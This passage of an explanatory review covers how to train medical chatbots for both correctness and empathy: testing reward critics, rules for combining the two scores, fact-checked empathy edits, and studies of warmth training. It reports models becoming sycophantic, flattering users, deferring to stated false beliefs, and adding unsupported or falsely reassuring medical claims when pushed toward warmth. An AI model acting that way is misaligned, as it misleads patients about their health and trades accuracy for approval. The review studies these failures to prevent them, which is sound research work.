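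Three of the four models rated the chatbot as more correct than the care team, while the clinicians rated the care team as more correct. The same three models rated the chatbot as more empathetic, as the clinicians did, but greatly exaggerated the difference. Used as critics, these models would have rewarded the chatbot's style and missed its mistakes. They are older models that received no examples, and newer ones may do better.

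In other studies, how often models and experts agree on correctness varies by subject. *CQA-Eval* (2025) cites one study in which experts agreed with a GPT-4 model about the correctness of clinical answers 75% of the time, and another that found much lower agreement in dietetics and mental health. The judge used to train Doctor-R1 also agreed only weakly with physicians.

Critics do better when they check separate facts against a trusted text. *From Generation to Collaboration* broke each reply into individual medical claims and had a language model check whether the physician's original supported them. Two urologists flagged possible inventions or inaccuracies in 32 of 163 edited replies, and the checker found a matching problem in 29 of those. It also raised some false alarms. Researchers reviewed 262 claims that it had marked as unsupported additions and confirmed 219. This kind of check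 only measures whether the facts match the physician's original, so it would miss a mistake or an omission in that original.

Correctness scores are easier to check than empathy scores because a team can look up the answer when raters disagree. Empathy has no such reference, so the best available standard is what trained raters and patients say about the particular reply.

### Testing a critic before training on it

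A single accuracy figure can hide that a reward model scores long replies too highly, depends on familiar replies or fails to separate tone from truth. A separate set of test pairs for each problem can reveal it. Two of these sets can follow the grid of four warfarin replies.

| Test set | How to build it | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs | Use questions that appear nowhere in the training data | The critic agrees with the raters much less than a new group of raters does |
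| Unseen models | Use replies from models that wrote none of the training replies | Accuracy falls sharply, while a strong general model's does not |
| Same facts, changed tone | Compare the neutral and empathic versions of the correct warfarin reply, then of the wrong one | The empathy score barely changes, or the correctness score changes too |
| Same tone, changed facts | Compare the correct and wrong versions of the empathic warfarin reply, then of the neutral one | The correctness score barely changes, or the empathy score changes too |
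| Matched length | Use replies with similar word counts, and add pairs in which the kinder reply is shorter | Accuracy is close to 50%, or the critic prefers the longer reply when it is less kind |

Several people should label each test pair. The team should keep every version of a test reply out of the training data, because if the critic is trained on one version, the others no longer test it on unfamiliar text. If the critic scores two replies together, the team should run every pair in both orders.

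For the two sets based on the warfarin grid, the size of the change in score is more informative than the percentage of correct choices. Suppose a warmer opening raises the empathy score by 2.0 points on average, and swapping in a false claim lowers it by 0.2, a tenth of the effect of tone. That is probably tolerable. If the false claim instead lowers the score by 1.0, the empathy score is partly a second correctness score, and a team that adds the two scores counts correctness twice.

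The team should report each set separately, alongside the human agreement for that set. About 300 pairs are enough to detect a serious fault, but reducing the margin of error to three points takes around 1,000. The team should also break down results by empathy item and subject, since a critic could do well on questions about sleep and badly on those about self-harm.

Passing these tests shows only that the critic works on the replies it has scored so far. Because the policy's writing keeps changing, the team should pause training at intervals, have people label a fresh sample that includes the highest-scoring replies, and run the comparisons again.

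## Combining correctness and empathy into one training signal

PPO and GRPO need a single number for each reply, so a team that scores correctness and empathy separately has to combine the two scores before training. The rule it picks determines how much kindness can make up for an error. Suppose the woman on warfarin could get either of two replies, and the critic scores both qualities from 0 to 1. Reply A tells her to avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin but offers no sympathy, so it scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for empathy. Reply B is kind about her sleepless nights and rules out ibuprofen, but it leaves out naproxen and aspirin, which carry the same risk, so it scores 0.6 for correctness and 0.9 for empathy.

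The table gives the combined scores under five rules, with the higher one in bold.

| Rule | Formula | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.5 × correctness + 0.5 × empathy | 0.65 | **0.75** |
| More weight on correctness | 0.7 × correctness + 0.3 × empathy | **0.75** | 0.69 |
| Harmonic mean | 2 ÷ (1/correctness + 1/empathy) | 0.55 | **0.72** |
| Penalty | empathy − 0.5 × (1 − correctness) | 0.35 | **0.70** |
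| Threshold | empathy if correctness is at least 0.8, otherwise −1 | **0.40** | −1 |

### Weighted sums, harmonic means and penalties

Most methods for training on several rewards use a weighted sum, as Li, Zhang and colleagues note in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025). Suppose correctness has weight w and empathy has weight 1 − w. Reply A, with 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for empathy, scores 0.4 + 0.5w. Reply B, with 0.6 for correctness and 0.9 for empathy, scores 0.9 − 0.3w. A therefore scores higher than B once w exceeds 0.625. A weight of 0.7 ranks A first, but empathy can still make up for errors. At that weight, a 0.1 drop in correctness lowers a reply's score by 0.07, which a gain of about 0.23 in empathy would offset.

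Points for good advice can also outweigh a penalty for unsafe advice within a purely medical score. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with rubrics that add and subtract points. In their illustrative rubric for chest pain, a reply earns two points for advising immediate evaluation, two for mentioning emergency services and one for listing warning signs, and loses two for unsafe medication instructions. A reply that does all four scores 3, while a safe reply that only advises immediate evaluation scores 2. With a reshaped version of such totals as the training reward, accuracy on 500 heart-related HealthBench examples rose from 0.362 to 0.502, and a clinician rated fewer than 2% of the replies unsafe.

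The harmonic mean falls sharply when either score is low, and it can't exceed twice the lower one. A reply with 0.2 for correctness and 1 for empathy gets 0.33, compared with 0.60 from a plain average. But A has the more uneven scores of the two warfarin replies, so the harmonic mean widens B's lead. The rule also treats the two qualities alike, so a reply with 0.4 for correctness and 0.9 for empathy would score the same as A. Higher empathy can still make up for some loss of correctness. If correctness falls from 0.6 to 0.5 while empathy rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the combined score rises from 0.60 to 0.64.

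A penalty proportional to the shortfall in correctness is equivalent to a weighted sum, even though it sounds stricter. A overtakes B only when the penalty's weight exceeds 1.67, which gives correctness 62.5% of the total weight, the same tipping point as before. A large fixed penalty for any dangerous claim works more like a threshold.

### Thresholds and constraints

With a correctness threshold of 0.8, only A passes, and B fails no matter how empathetic it is. The veto in Doctor-R1's reward works this way. But a threshold only works if the correctness score estimates something definite, such as the chance that a clinician would find a false claim.

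A threshold also makes errors in the correctness score matter more. If the critic overestimates B's correctness by 0.2, B passes and beats A by 0.9 to 0.4. If every reply to a question falls below 0.8, they all score −1, and the policy learns nothing from that question under GRPO. One fix is to score failing replies as correctness − 1. B then gets −0.4, a worse reply with 0.3 for correctness gets −0.7, and every passing reply still gets at least 0. Above the threshold, greater correctness doesn't raise the reward unless the team adds a small weight for it.

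A constraint with a learned multiplier also sets a minimum for correctness. The goal is the highest average empathy that the policy can reach with an average correctness of at least 0.8, and the score for each reply becomes

empathy + λ × (correctness − 0.8)

The multiplier λ is a weight that changes during training, so the team doesn't have to guess it in advance. It rises while average correctness is below 0.8 and falls while average correctness is above 0.8, but it never drops below zero.

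Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this method to balance helpfulness against harm. It trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then maximises the reward while keeping the cost at or below zero. Li, Zhang and colleagues, who propose a rival method, describe Safe RLHF as more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF because the policy and the multiplier must be adjusted together.

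Another weakness is that a constraint on average correctness permits individual bad replies. Suppose, for simplicity, that the policy can write only A or B and always writes whichever scores higher, and that λ changes each round by half the gap between the average correctness and the minimum of 0.8. At first λ is zero and the policy writes B. B's correctness is 0.2 below the minimum, so λ rises by 0.1 a round and passes the tipping point of 1.67 after 17 rounds. The policy then switches to A, whose correctness is 0.1 above the minimum, and λ starts to fall. Soon the policy is writing A twice for every B. Average correctness is then exactly 0.8, which meets the constraint, but one patient in three gets the reply that leaves out naproxen and aspirin. A real policy changes more gradually, but it can still meet the constraint while giving some patients bad replies.

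### Scores on different scales

The tipping point of 0.625 assumes that both scores run from 0 to 1. If the empathy model uses a scale of 0 to 10 for the same judgements, A gets 4 and B gets 9, and A wins only when the weight on correctness exceeds 0.943. A team that chose 0.7 to protect correctness would then train its model to write replies like B.

The policy learns from differences between the total scores of its replies. If empathy accounts for nearly all of those differences, it also accounts for nearly all of the gradient, which determines how training changes the model. GRPO doesn't correct this by itself, because it rescales the total score within each group of replies, after the correctness and empathy scores have been combined.

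Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, faced this problem when they combined yes-or-no formatting rules with continuous scores from several reward models, starting from Alibaba's QuarkMed. Before reinforcement learning, they have the SFT model answer a set of questions and record the mean and standard deviation of each reward. During training they convert every score to

(score − starting mean) ÷ starting standard deviation

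and cap extreme values, for example at 5 and −5. The mean and standard deviation stay fixed, because recalculating them as the policy changed would keep moving the target.

Subtracting the starting model's mean from each score and dividing by its standard deviation makes correctness and empathy comparable, whether empathy was scored out of 1 or out of 10. Suppose response A scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for empathy, while response B scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the starting model's correctness scores have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and its empathy scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, A's normalised scores are 1 and −0.5, and B's are −2 and 2. With equal weights, A wins by 0.5 to 0. If the two standard deviations were swapped, B would win by 3 to −0.5. The team therefore still has to decide how much each quality matters.

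Xu and colleagues tried two ways of adjusting the reward weights during training. The first was meant to give every reward an equal share of the total, but it made training unstable. Formatting is easy to learn, so its score rose quickly and the scheme cut its weight. The model's formatting then got worse, and the scheme raised the weight again. The second scheme multiplies each reward's base weight by three factors.

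| Factor | Formula | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | exp(α × shortfall from a target score) | More weight on whatever the model does worst |
| Pessimism | exp(β × shortfall of average confidence below 0.5) | More weight where replies are likely to fail |
| Redundancy | 1 ÷ (1 + the sizes of its correlations with the other rewards) | Less weight on rewards that measure the same thing |

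With α at 2, a reward that is 0.2 short of its target gets about 1.5 times its base weight. The redundancy factor ignores the sign of a correlation, so if correctness and empathy had a correlation of −0.6, each would lose more than a third of its weight as though it duplicated the other.

Senior physicians compared the resulting models on 100 hard cases without knowing which model had written each reply. They found nine severe errors with the three-factor weights and 21 with equal shares. They preferred the three-factor model's reply in 32 cases and the other model's in 15, and rated the other 53 as ties. The reduction in severe errors is valuable, but equal shares were a weak baseline because training with them was so unstable. A model trained with sensible fixed weights would have been a stronger baseline.

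Xu and colleagues also removed each factor in turn:

- Without the difficulty factor, the honesty score, which measures medical accuracy, fell steadily and dropped below zero.
- Without the pessimism factor, the score for practicality got worse late in training.
- Without the redundancy factor, honesty improved more slowly, and the score based on users' likes and dislikes ended up lower.

These results are training curves from reward models, not physicians' judgements. None of the three tests removed the normalisation, so they don't show how much it helped. Xu and colleagues also don't report a separate score for empathy.

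An experiment with users' likes and dislikes comes closest to testing a reward for pleasing people. Training with normalised rewards raised honesty from 0.770 to 0.830. Adding a reward model trained on likes and dislikes lowered honesty to 0.779 and made the replies 28% shorter. In a separate online test of training on user feedback, the completion rate, which the researchers treat as a sign that users will return, rose from 64% to 70%. The two tests may not have used the same model, but together they suggest that a reward can please users while undoing most of a gain in accuracy.

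In *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation*, Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2024) had already experimented with automatic weights while training models to write reflections, in which a counsellor restates what a client has said or implied. They used a bandit algorithm, which tries different options and favours those that work well, to adjust the weights on fluency, coherence and reflection quality. They report better results than simpler ways of combining the rewards, but none of the three rewards measures medical accuracy.

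### The Pareto front

One reply dominates another if it is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. The replies that no other reply dominates form the Pareto front. A and B are both on it, since A is more correct and B is more empathetic.

Suppose a third reply, C, scores 0.8 for correctness and 0.55 for empathy. C is also on the front, but no weighted sum ranks it first. With a weight of 0.625 on correctness, C scores 0.706 while A and B both score 0.713, and at any other weight either A or B is further ahead. A correctness threshold of 0.8 does select C, because C meets it and scores higher for empathy than A. A weighted sum therefore cannot select some good compromises, however carefully a team tunes the weight.

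Li, Zhang and colleagues combine gradients instead of scores. Each objective has its own gradient, the change to the model that would improve that objective fastest, and a longer gradient means faster improvement. They started from multiple-gradient descent, a 2012 method that finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients. A small step in that direction improves every objective, unless the average is zero, in which case no small step can improve them all.

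Suppose the gradient for correctness has length 10, the gradient for empathy has length 1, and they are at right angles. Adding them would improve correctness 100 times as fast as empathy. Multiple-gradient descent improves both at the same rate, even if empathy is already good and correctness is poor. GAPO, a method by Li, Zhang and colleagues, first divides each gradient by its length. Correctness then improves ten times as fast as empathy, and multiplying one of the scores by ten no longer changes the direction of the update. Another version divides by the square of the length, which favours the longer gradient more strongly. To save memory, GAPO calculates these gradients only for the model's last layer.

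They tested GAPO on helpfulness and harmlessness, starting from a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model. The table shows results from one of their two datasets.

| Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| PPO for helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| PPO for harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
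| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| GAPO, dividing by length | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |
| GAPO, dividing by length squared | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82% |

Both versions of GAPO dominate Safe RLHF. Li, Zhang and colleagues criticise Safe RLHF for often producing harmless but unhelpful replies, yet in this comparison it made the model more helpful and hardly any safer. This may be partly because a constraint gives no reward for safety beyond the required level.

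Being on the Pareto front doesn't mean a model is safe for patients. The model trained only for helpfulness is on the front because no other model in the table is more helpful, but only 39% of its replies are harmless. GAPO can also give each objective a chosen weight after evening out the gradients, but this doesn't set a minimum for correctness.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, used a simpler method. They trained one small reward model to score replies for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and used the equally weighted average of the four scores as the reward for GRPO. They used 7,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies and kept 1,000 of them for testing. In their smallest model, safety rose from 0.42 to 0.70 and politeness from 0.48 to 0.59, and the other two scores also improved. Because the four scores stay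 separate until they are averaged, a team can see which one is lagging and change its weight. But they measured the results with the same reward model they used in training. Equal weights also mean that a gain in politeness cancels out an equal loss in safety.

### PERM, a reward for three parts of empathy

In *PERM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) combined a harmonic mean with a penalty to train models for emotional support. They based the reward on the empathy cycle, which the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard described in 1981. In this cycle, a listener takes in what someone is going through (resonation) and puts that understanding into words (expression), and the other person senses whether the listener has understood (reception). Wang and colleagues argue that rewarding expression alone encourages stock phrases, while basing the reward only on the user's needs encourages practical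 but cold replies.

The policy writes an analysis of the person's situation, then a reply. GPT-4o-mini scores them with a separate prompt for each quality, and the researchers convert the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Score | What the judge assesses | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Resonation | The analysis | Identifying the emotion, its cause and any unstated need |
| Expression | The reply | Natural, specific wording that suits the person's mood |
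| Reception | The reply, from the user's point of view | Meeting the unstated need, so that the user feels moved and wants to keep talking |
| Quality | The reply | Being useful, clear, concise, neutral and accurate |

The reward is then

3 ÷ (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception) + 0.5 × (quality − 1)

If resonation and expression are both 0.8 and reception is 0.4, the harmonic mean is 0.60, compared with a plain average of 0.67. A quality score of 0.8 subtracts 0.10, which leaves a reward of 0.50. Very long replies lose further points.

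Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 3,000 scenarios based on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about everyday emotions. Its score on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence that a language model marks out of 100, rose from 60.1 to 66.6. The model reached 62.3 when trained with a general-purpose reward model, and fine-tuning on human-written replies lowered its score to 38.2. The gain was larger for Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 53.8 to 63.3, and smaller for Qwen3-4B, which already scored 83.1 and reached 85.7.

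The researchers also asked 68 people to compare replies. On EQ-Bench3 scenarios, PERM won 68.8% of the empathy comparisons with the original model and 66.7% of those with the model trained on the general reward. On EmpatheticDialogues, it won 62.5% of comparisons with the original model but tied with the general-reward model at 50%. People noticed an improvement, but its size is uncertain because the margins of error are about ten points.

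To find out which parts mattered, Wang and colleagues removed each score from the reward and trained the model again.

| Reward used in training | Depth of insight (0–20) | Warmth (0–20) | Practical emotional intelligence (0–20) | Overall (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 12.0 | 10.4 | 11.4 | 60.1 |
| Full PERM | 13.8 | 12.7 | 13.4 | 66.6 |
| Without resonation | 12.4 | 11.8 | 12.6 | 62.3 |
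| Without expression | 13.7 | 12.1 | 13.6 | 66.2 |
| Without reception | 13.4 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 65.6 |
| Without the quality penalty | 13.4 | 13.1 | 12.5 | 64.9 |

Most of the improvement depended on resonation, so rewarding the model for working out what a person feels before it replies seems to help. Removing the quality penalty made the model warmer but less practical, and it began to flatter users without solving their problems. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 1.0 barely changed the overall score, from 66.2 to 66.4.

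The expression score contributed surprisingly little, possibly because its published prompt has a space for the analysis, where the formula uses the reply. If training used the prompt as published, the judge never scored the wording that a user would see. The researchers didn't compare the harmonic mean with a plain average, so it isn't clear that the harmonic mean contributed to the gain.

For medical use, the main weakness is the quality score. Its prompt includes accuracy as a criterion but gives the judge no reference answer, so the judge has to rely on what it learned in training. Accuracy is also only one of five parts of the score, each worth 20 points out of 100. A reply that loses every point for accuracy and none elsewhere has a quality of 0.8, which lowers its reward by 0.10. A modest gain in empathy would offset that. EQ-Bench3 doesn't measure how this training affects a model's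 recall of facts, but a later experiment tested this.

The reception score would also need to change, because it is highest when a reply leaves the user eager to continue the conversation. A good reply to the woman on warfarin should get her to stop chatting and call her doctor. A medical version could keep the three empathy scores but count them only for replies that first pass a separate correctness check.

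### Editing a correct draft for empathy

Another approach is to handle correctness and empathy in separate steps. A clinician or a model writes a correct draft, a second model edits it for empathy, and a fact check compares the two versions. Given reply A, the editor would try to raise empathy from 0.4 while keeping correctness at 0.9. As long as the edit leaves the medical content unchanged, nobody has to decide how much added empathy would offset an error.

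*From Generation to Collaboration* tested this approach on 163 messages that patients had sent to a hospital after prostate cancer surgery, along with the physicians' replies, which averaged 66 words. A language model that sorted the questions classified 91% as needing information from the patient's records, which a chatbot given only the question wouldn't have. The researchers gave each question and the physician's reply to four models and told them to make the reply more empathetic without changing its meaning.

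The fact check measures fact recall, the share of the physician's medical facts that the edit keeps, and fact precision, the share of the edit's facts that the physician's reply supports. If a reply contains five facts and the edit keeps four and adds an unsupported one, recall and precision are both 80%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 92% and a precision of 91%. The other three models had recall of only 78–80% and precision of 75–79%.

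The models added the most to short replies. When the original was under 200 characters, Gemini's edits contained on average 1.45 times as many facts as the original, and Qwen3's contained 1.90 times as many. Gemini's additions mostly followed from what the physician had written, but the other models' precision was 12 to 23 points lower on short replies than on long ones. This is a serious drawback because short, curt replies most need editing.

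The urologists flagged 32 edits, all made by Llama 3.1. Thirteen suggested follow-up that the physician hadn't mentioned, and 11 contained an assumption or an error about the patient's condition. Four gave false reassurance or caused needless worry, and four added unnecessary advice, such as that a more cushioned seat might help. Most of these additions sound considerate, so a reward for empathy alone could easily encourage them.

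The researchers then asked Gemini for increasing amounts of empathy.

| Instruction | Fact precision | Facts in the edit for each fact in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic | 91% | 1.45 |
| Highly empathic | 80% | 2.24 |
| Extremely empathic | 78% | 2.41 |

Fact recall stayed about the same, so the stronger instructions mainly led Gemini to add unsupported claims. This is evidence of a trade-off within editing, but it comes from changing a prompt and doesn't show what happens when a model is trained for empathy.

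After reviewing the first edits, the researchers added explicit limits to the prompt on what the editor could change. They compared edits made with this stricter prompt to edits made with the simple one and to replies that Gemini wrote from scratch, using the 14 questions that didn't need patients' records.

| How Gemini produced the reply | Fact recall | Fact precision |
|---|---|---|
| From the question alone | 39% | 40% |
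| Editing with the simple prompt | 95% | 89% |
| Editing with the stricter prompt | 99% | 93% |

These figures pool the facts from all 14 messages. Calculating recall for each message and then averaging lowers it to 93% for the stricter prompt, and 14 messages are too few to prove that the prompt is safe. The low scores for replies written from scratch show only that their claims differed from what the physician had said, not that most of them were false.

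The stricter prompt produced somewhat less empathetic edits than the simple prompt. Two language models judged the stricter prompt's edits more empathetic than the physicians' replies in over 90% of comparisons across all 163 messages. But when they judged the two prompts' edits to differ, they usually judged the simple prompt's more empathetic. In a few cases they judged the physician's original more empathetic than the edit, sometimes because the edit had removed a personal detail such as a reference to an earlier conversation.

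The study used the fact check only to measure edits. A hospital could also use it as a gate, sending the edit if it kept every fact and added none, and otherwise sending the original. The gate would reject some good edits, because when the researchers reviewed 191 facts that the check had marked as lost, they found 52 still there in different words. This mistake is tolerable because the patient would still get the physician's reply, without the added sympathy. The check could also provide a reward for training the editor, where an edit that passes receives its empathy score and one that fails receives −1.

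The study edited only replies written by physicians. A chatbot working alone has no trusted draft to compare with, so its draft would have to be verified some other way before editing. If the draft for the woman on warfarin were correct, an editor could add a sentence about her three nights without sleep, and the check should reject any version that also told her a few days of ibuprofen won't hurt.

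## Whether training for empathy costs accuracy

When researchers asked Gemini to make physicians' replies more and more empathetic, it added more unsupported claims. That experiment changed only the prompt, not the model, and researchers disagree about how training for warmth affects accuracy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) found that models fine-tuned to sound warmer made more mistakes. Later that year, Shi and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the empathy evaluators described earlier, found a similar loss of accuracy after training on the same kind of data with its tone unchanged.

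Both teams relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which doesn't involve a critic. Reinforcement learning does, but the two papers together report only one such training run.

### Five models trained on warmer replies

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. The sample was balanced across six kinds of request, including factual questions, coding and advice. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite every reply to sound like a close and supportive friend while keeping the facts unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, from Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters up to GPT-4o. To confirm that the models had become warmer, they used SocioT Warmth. This metric has the weaknesses described earlier, but human raters agreed with it here.

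They tested the models on four sets of questions with known answers. MedQA contains medical exam questions, which the researchers turned into messages about a relative ("My brother, a 15-year-old"). TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and a set they call Disinfo covers conspiracy theories. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The original models got 4% to 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the test.

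| Questions | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| MedQA | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | 4.9 |
| **All four, adjusted for model and test** | **7.43** |
| With a statement of sadness added | 11.9 |
| With admiration for the model added | 5.24 |
| With a false belief added | 11 |
| With a false belief and an emotion added | 12.1 |

A typical statement of sadness was "I'm feeling down about everything lately." To express a false belief, the user said they believed a specific wrong answer.

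The averages hide large differences between models. An earlier version of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, gives each model's loss of accuracy across the four tests, in percentage points:

| Model | Plain question | Sadness | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
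| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |

The abstracts of both versions mention error rates rising by 10 to 30 points, but on plain questions only Mistral's rose that much on average. When the questions expressed sadness, the increase was much larger for three models and slightly smaller for the other two.

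### Why warmth might bring errors with it

Ibrahim and colleagues base their explanation on how people talk. Someone who wants to seem warm pays attention to the other person's feelings and often avoids contradicting them, softening hard truths or telling white lies to keep the peace. Language models learn from text that people wrote, where caring phrases and accommodating behaviour appear together. If a model has learned the two as one pattern, training it to use the phrases will also make it more accommodating.

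This hypothesis predicts the largest losses where a correct answer has to contradict the user, which fits the 11-point increase in errors when users stated false beliefs. It explains errors on plain questions less well, because the user has made no claim to correct. In one example from the preprint, a user asked the warm GPT-4o which war without American involvement had the most casualties. It answered World War II, then added that the United States had played a significant role in it. The user hadn't suggested that answer, so the error didn't come from deferring to the user.

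The researchers tested several other explanations:

- **General damage.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. The exception was Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.
- **Shorter replies.** Warm replies averaged 734 characters and the originals 877. Adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.
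- **Fine-tuning of any kind.** The researchers trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with replies in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The results ranged from 3 points more errors than the original model to 13 points fewer. The cold models made consistently fewer errors than the warm ones.
- **The training method.** Telling three models to be warm in a system prompt, with no training, also tended to lower accuracy, but by less and not in every case.

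The cold models are the strongest evidence that warmth caused the loss of accuracy. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If the first rewrite had introduced factual errors, the cold replies would probably have contained them too, yet the cold models lost little or no accuracy.

### The same kind of data with no change of tone

Shi and colleagues argue that a study needs a control trained on the same conversations with no particular tone, to separate the effect of warm rewriting from the effect of the conversations. They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions. The no-tone version kept ChatGPT's original replies, and the warm version used Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth prompt. The adaptive version matched its tone to the request: direct for facts and code,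 firm for correcting a user, professional for medicine and other high-stakes topics, and warm for emotional support.

The researchers trained three eight-billion-parameter models on each version: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and a DeepSeek-R1 model built on Qwen3. The table shows the share of medical questions each model got right. MedQA was multiple choice here. Medical-o1 required a reasoned answer, and GPT-4o compared the conclusion with a reference.

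| Test | Model | Before training | No-tone | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Llama | 59% | 57% | 56% | 61% |
| MedQA | Qwen | 66% | 63% | 62% | 61% |
| MedQA | DeepSeek | 68% | 58% | 59% | 58% |
| Medical-o1 | Llama | 43% | 42% | 41% | 43% |
| Medical-o1 | Qwen | 49% | 37% | 35% | 39% |
| Medical-o1 | DeepSeek | 47% | 37% | 37% | 36% |

On average, training on unmodified replies lowered accuracy by 5 points on MedQA and almost 8 on Medical-o1. Making the replies warm lowered it by less than half a point more on MedQA and one point more on Medical-o1. If the warm models were compared only with the original models, the whole loss would appear to come from warmth.

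The next table averages the three models' scores on some of the other tests. MASK measures honesty by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. CounselBench contains mental-health questions, and GPT-4o scored the models' replies for empathy.

| Test | Before training | No-tone | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
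| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| MASK honesty | 50% | 46% | 55% | 70% |
| GSM8K | 68% | 55% | 60% | 62% |
| CounselBench empathy (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.16 | 4.26 | 3.28 |

Leaving out CounselBench, the warm version scored higher than the no-tone version in 16 of 30 comparisons (three models on ten tests), lower in 11, and the same in three. The one hint that warmth itself lowers accuracy is on TriviaQA, where the warm versions of Llama and Qwen each scored 4 points below their no-tone versions, close to the loss that Ibrahim and colleagues found on that test. But DeepSeek's warm version scored 9 points higher than its no-tone version.

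Shi and colleagues blame a distribution shift between the training data and the tests. ShareGPT contains long conversations on many subjects, while most of the tests consist of separate factual or reasoning questions.

### Training data closer to the tests

To test that explanation, they built a second dataset of 4,803 examples from sources that matched the tests, including training questions from MedQA and Medical-o1. GPT-4o wrote one set of warm replies and another in a tone suited to the subject. The table shows the change from the original model, in percentage points except for CounselBench.

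| Test | Llama, warm | Llama, adaptive | Qwen, warm | Qwen, adaptive | DeepSeek, warm | DeepSeek, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0 | −4 | +2 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Medical-o1 | +4 | +3 | −6 | −4 | −1 | +1 |
| TruthfulQA | 0 | −3 | −2 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| TriviaQA | 0 | +1 | −3 | +3 | 0 | −4 |
| MASK honesty | −23 | −8 | −9 | +20 | −13 | −6 |
| CounselBench | +0.14 | +0.10 | −0.39 | −0.26 | +0.09 | +0.03 |

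Most of the losses shrank, and the warm models lost little accuracy on medical questions, except for Qwen on Medical-o1. This shows that a model can learn a warm style without becoming much worse at medicine. The reason the losses shrank is unclear, because the new dataset differed from the earlier one in several ways. Its questions resembled the tests, it had less than a third as many examples, and GPT-4o wrote its replies. Shi and colleagues also didn't train a no-tone version on it, so their second experiment lacks the control that made the first persuasive.

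The honesty scores are evidence against the claim that warmth is harmless. All three models became less honest after warm training, and all three scored 7 to 29 points higher with the adaptive tone than with the warm one. Both versions used the same questions, so tone is the likely cause. MASK has only 125 questions, but the gap is hard to dismiss because it is in the same direction in all three models.

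The adaptive tone lowered MedQA scores in every model, although medical questions were among those that received a professional tone. These differences are small, and the test seems noisy, since the untrained Llama scored 59% here but 55% in another of the paper's experiments, while its other ten scores matched. The clearer drawback is lower empathy than with uniformly warm training. When Shi and colleagues applied six empathy evaluators to the three models, the uniformly warm version scored higher than both the adaptive version and the original in 17 of 18 comparisons.

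### Why the two controls disagree

The cold replies left accuracy intact in one study, while the untouched replies lowered it in the other. Both controls used ShareGPT conversations, so a mismatch between long chats and short test questions can't fully explain the difference. Much else differed between the experiments:

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,617, seen twice | 15,870, seen once |
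| Learning rate | 0.00001 (open models) | 0.00002 |
| Control replies | Cold rewrites by GPT-4o | ChatGPT's originals |
| Models in the control | Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek-R1 8B |
| MedQA and TruthfulQA | Free text | Multiple choice |
| TriviaQA | Marked by GPT-4o | Exact match with the answer |
| Sycophancy test | False beliefs about facts | Opinions on politics, philosophy and research |

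The source of the replies is probably an important difference. ShareGPT's original replies came from ChatGPT in 2023 or earlier, so the no-tone control trained newer models to imitate an older one. The control may have hurt the DeepSeek model in another way, since its developers had trained it to reason at length before answering and ChatGPT's replies contain no such reasoning. GPT-4o had rewritten the cold replies to be short and direct, which seems to have helped. In the preprint, Llama 70B became 7 points more accurate on plain questions after cold training.

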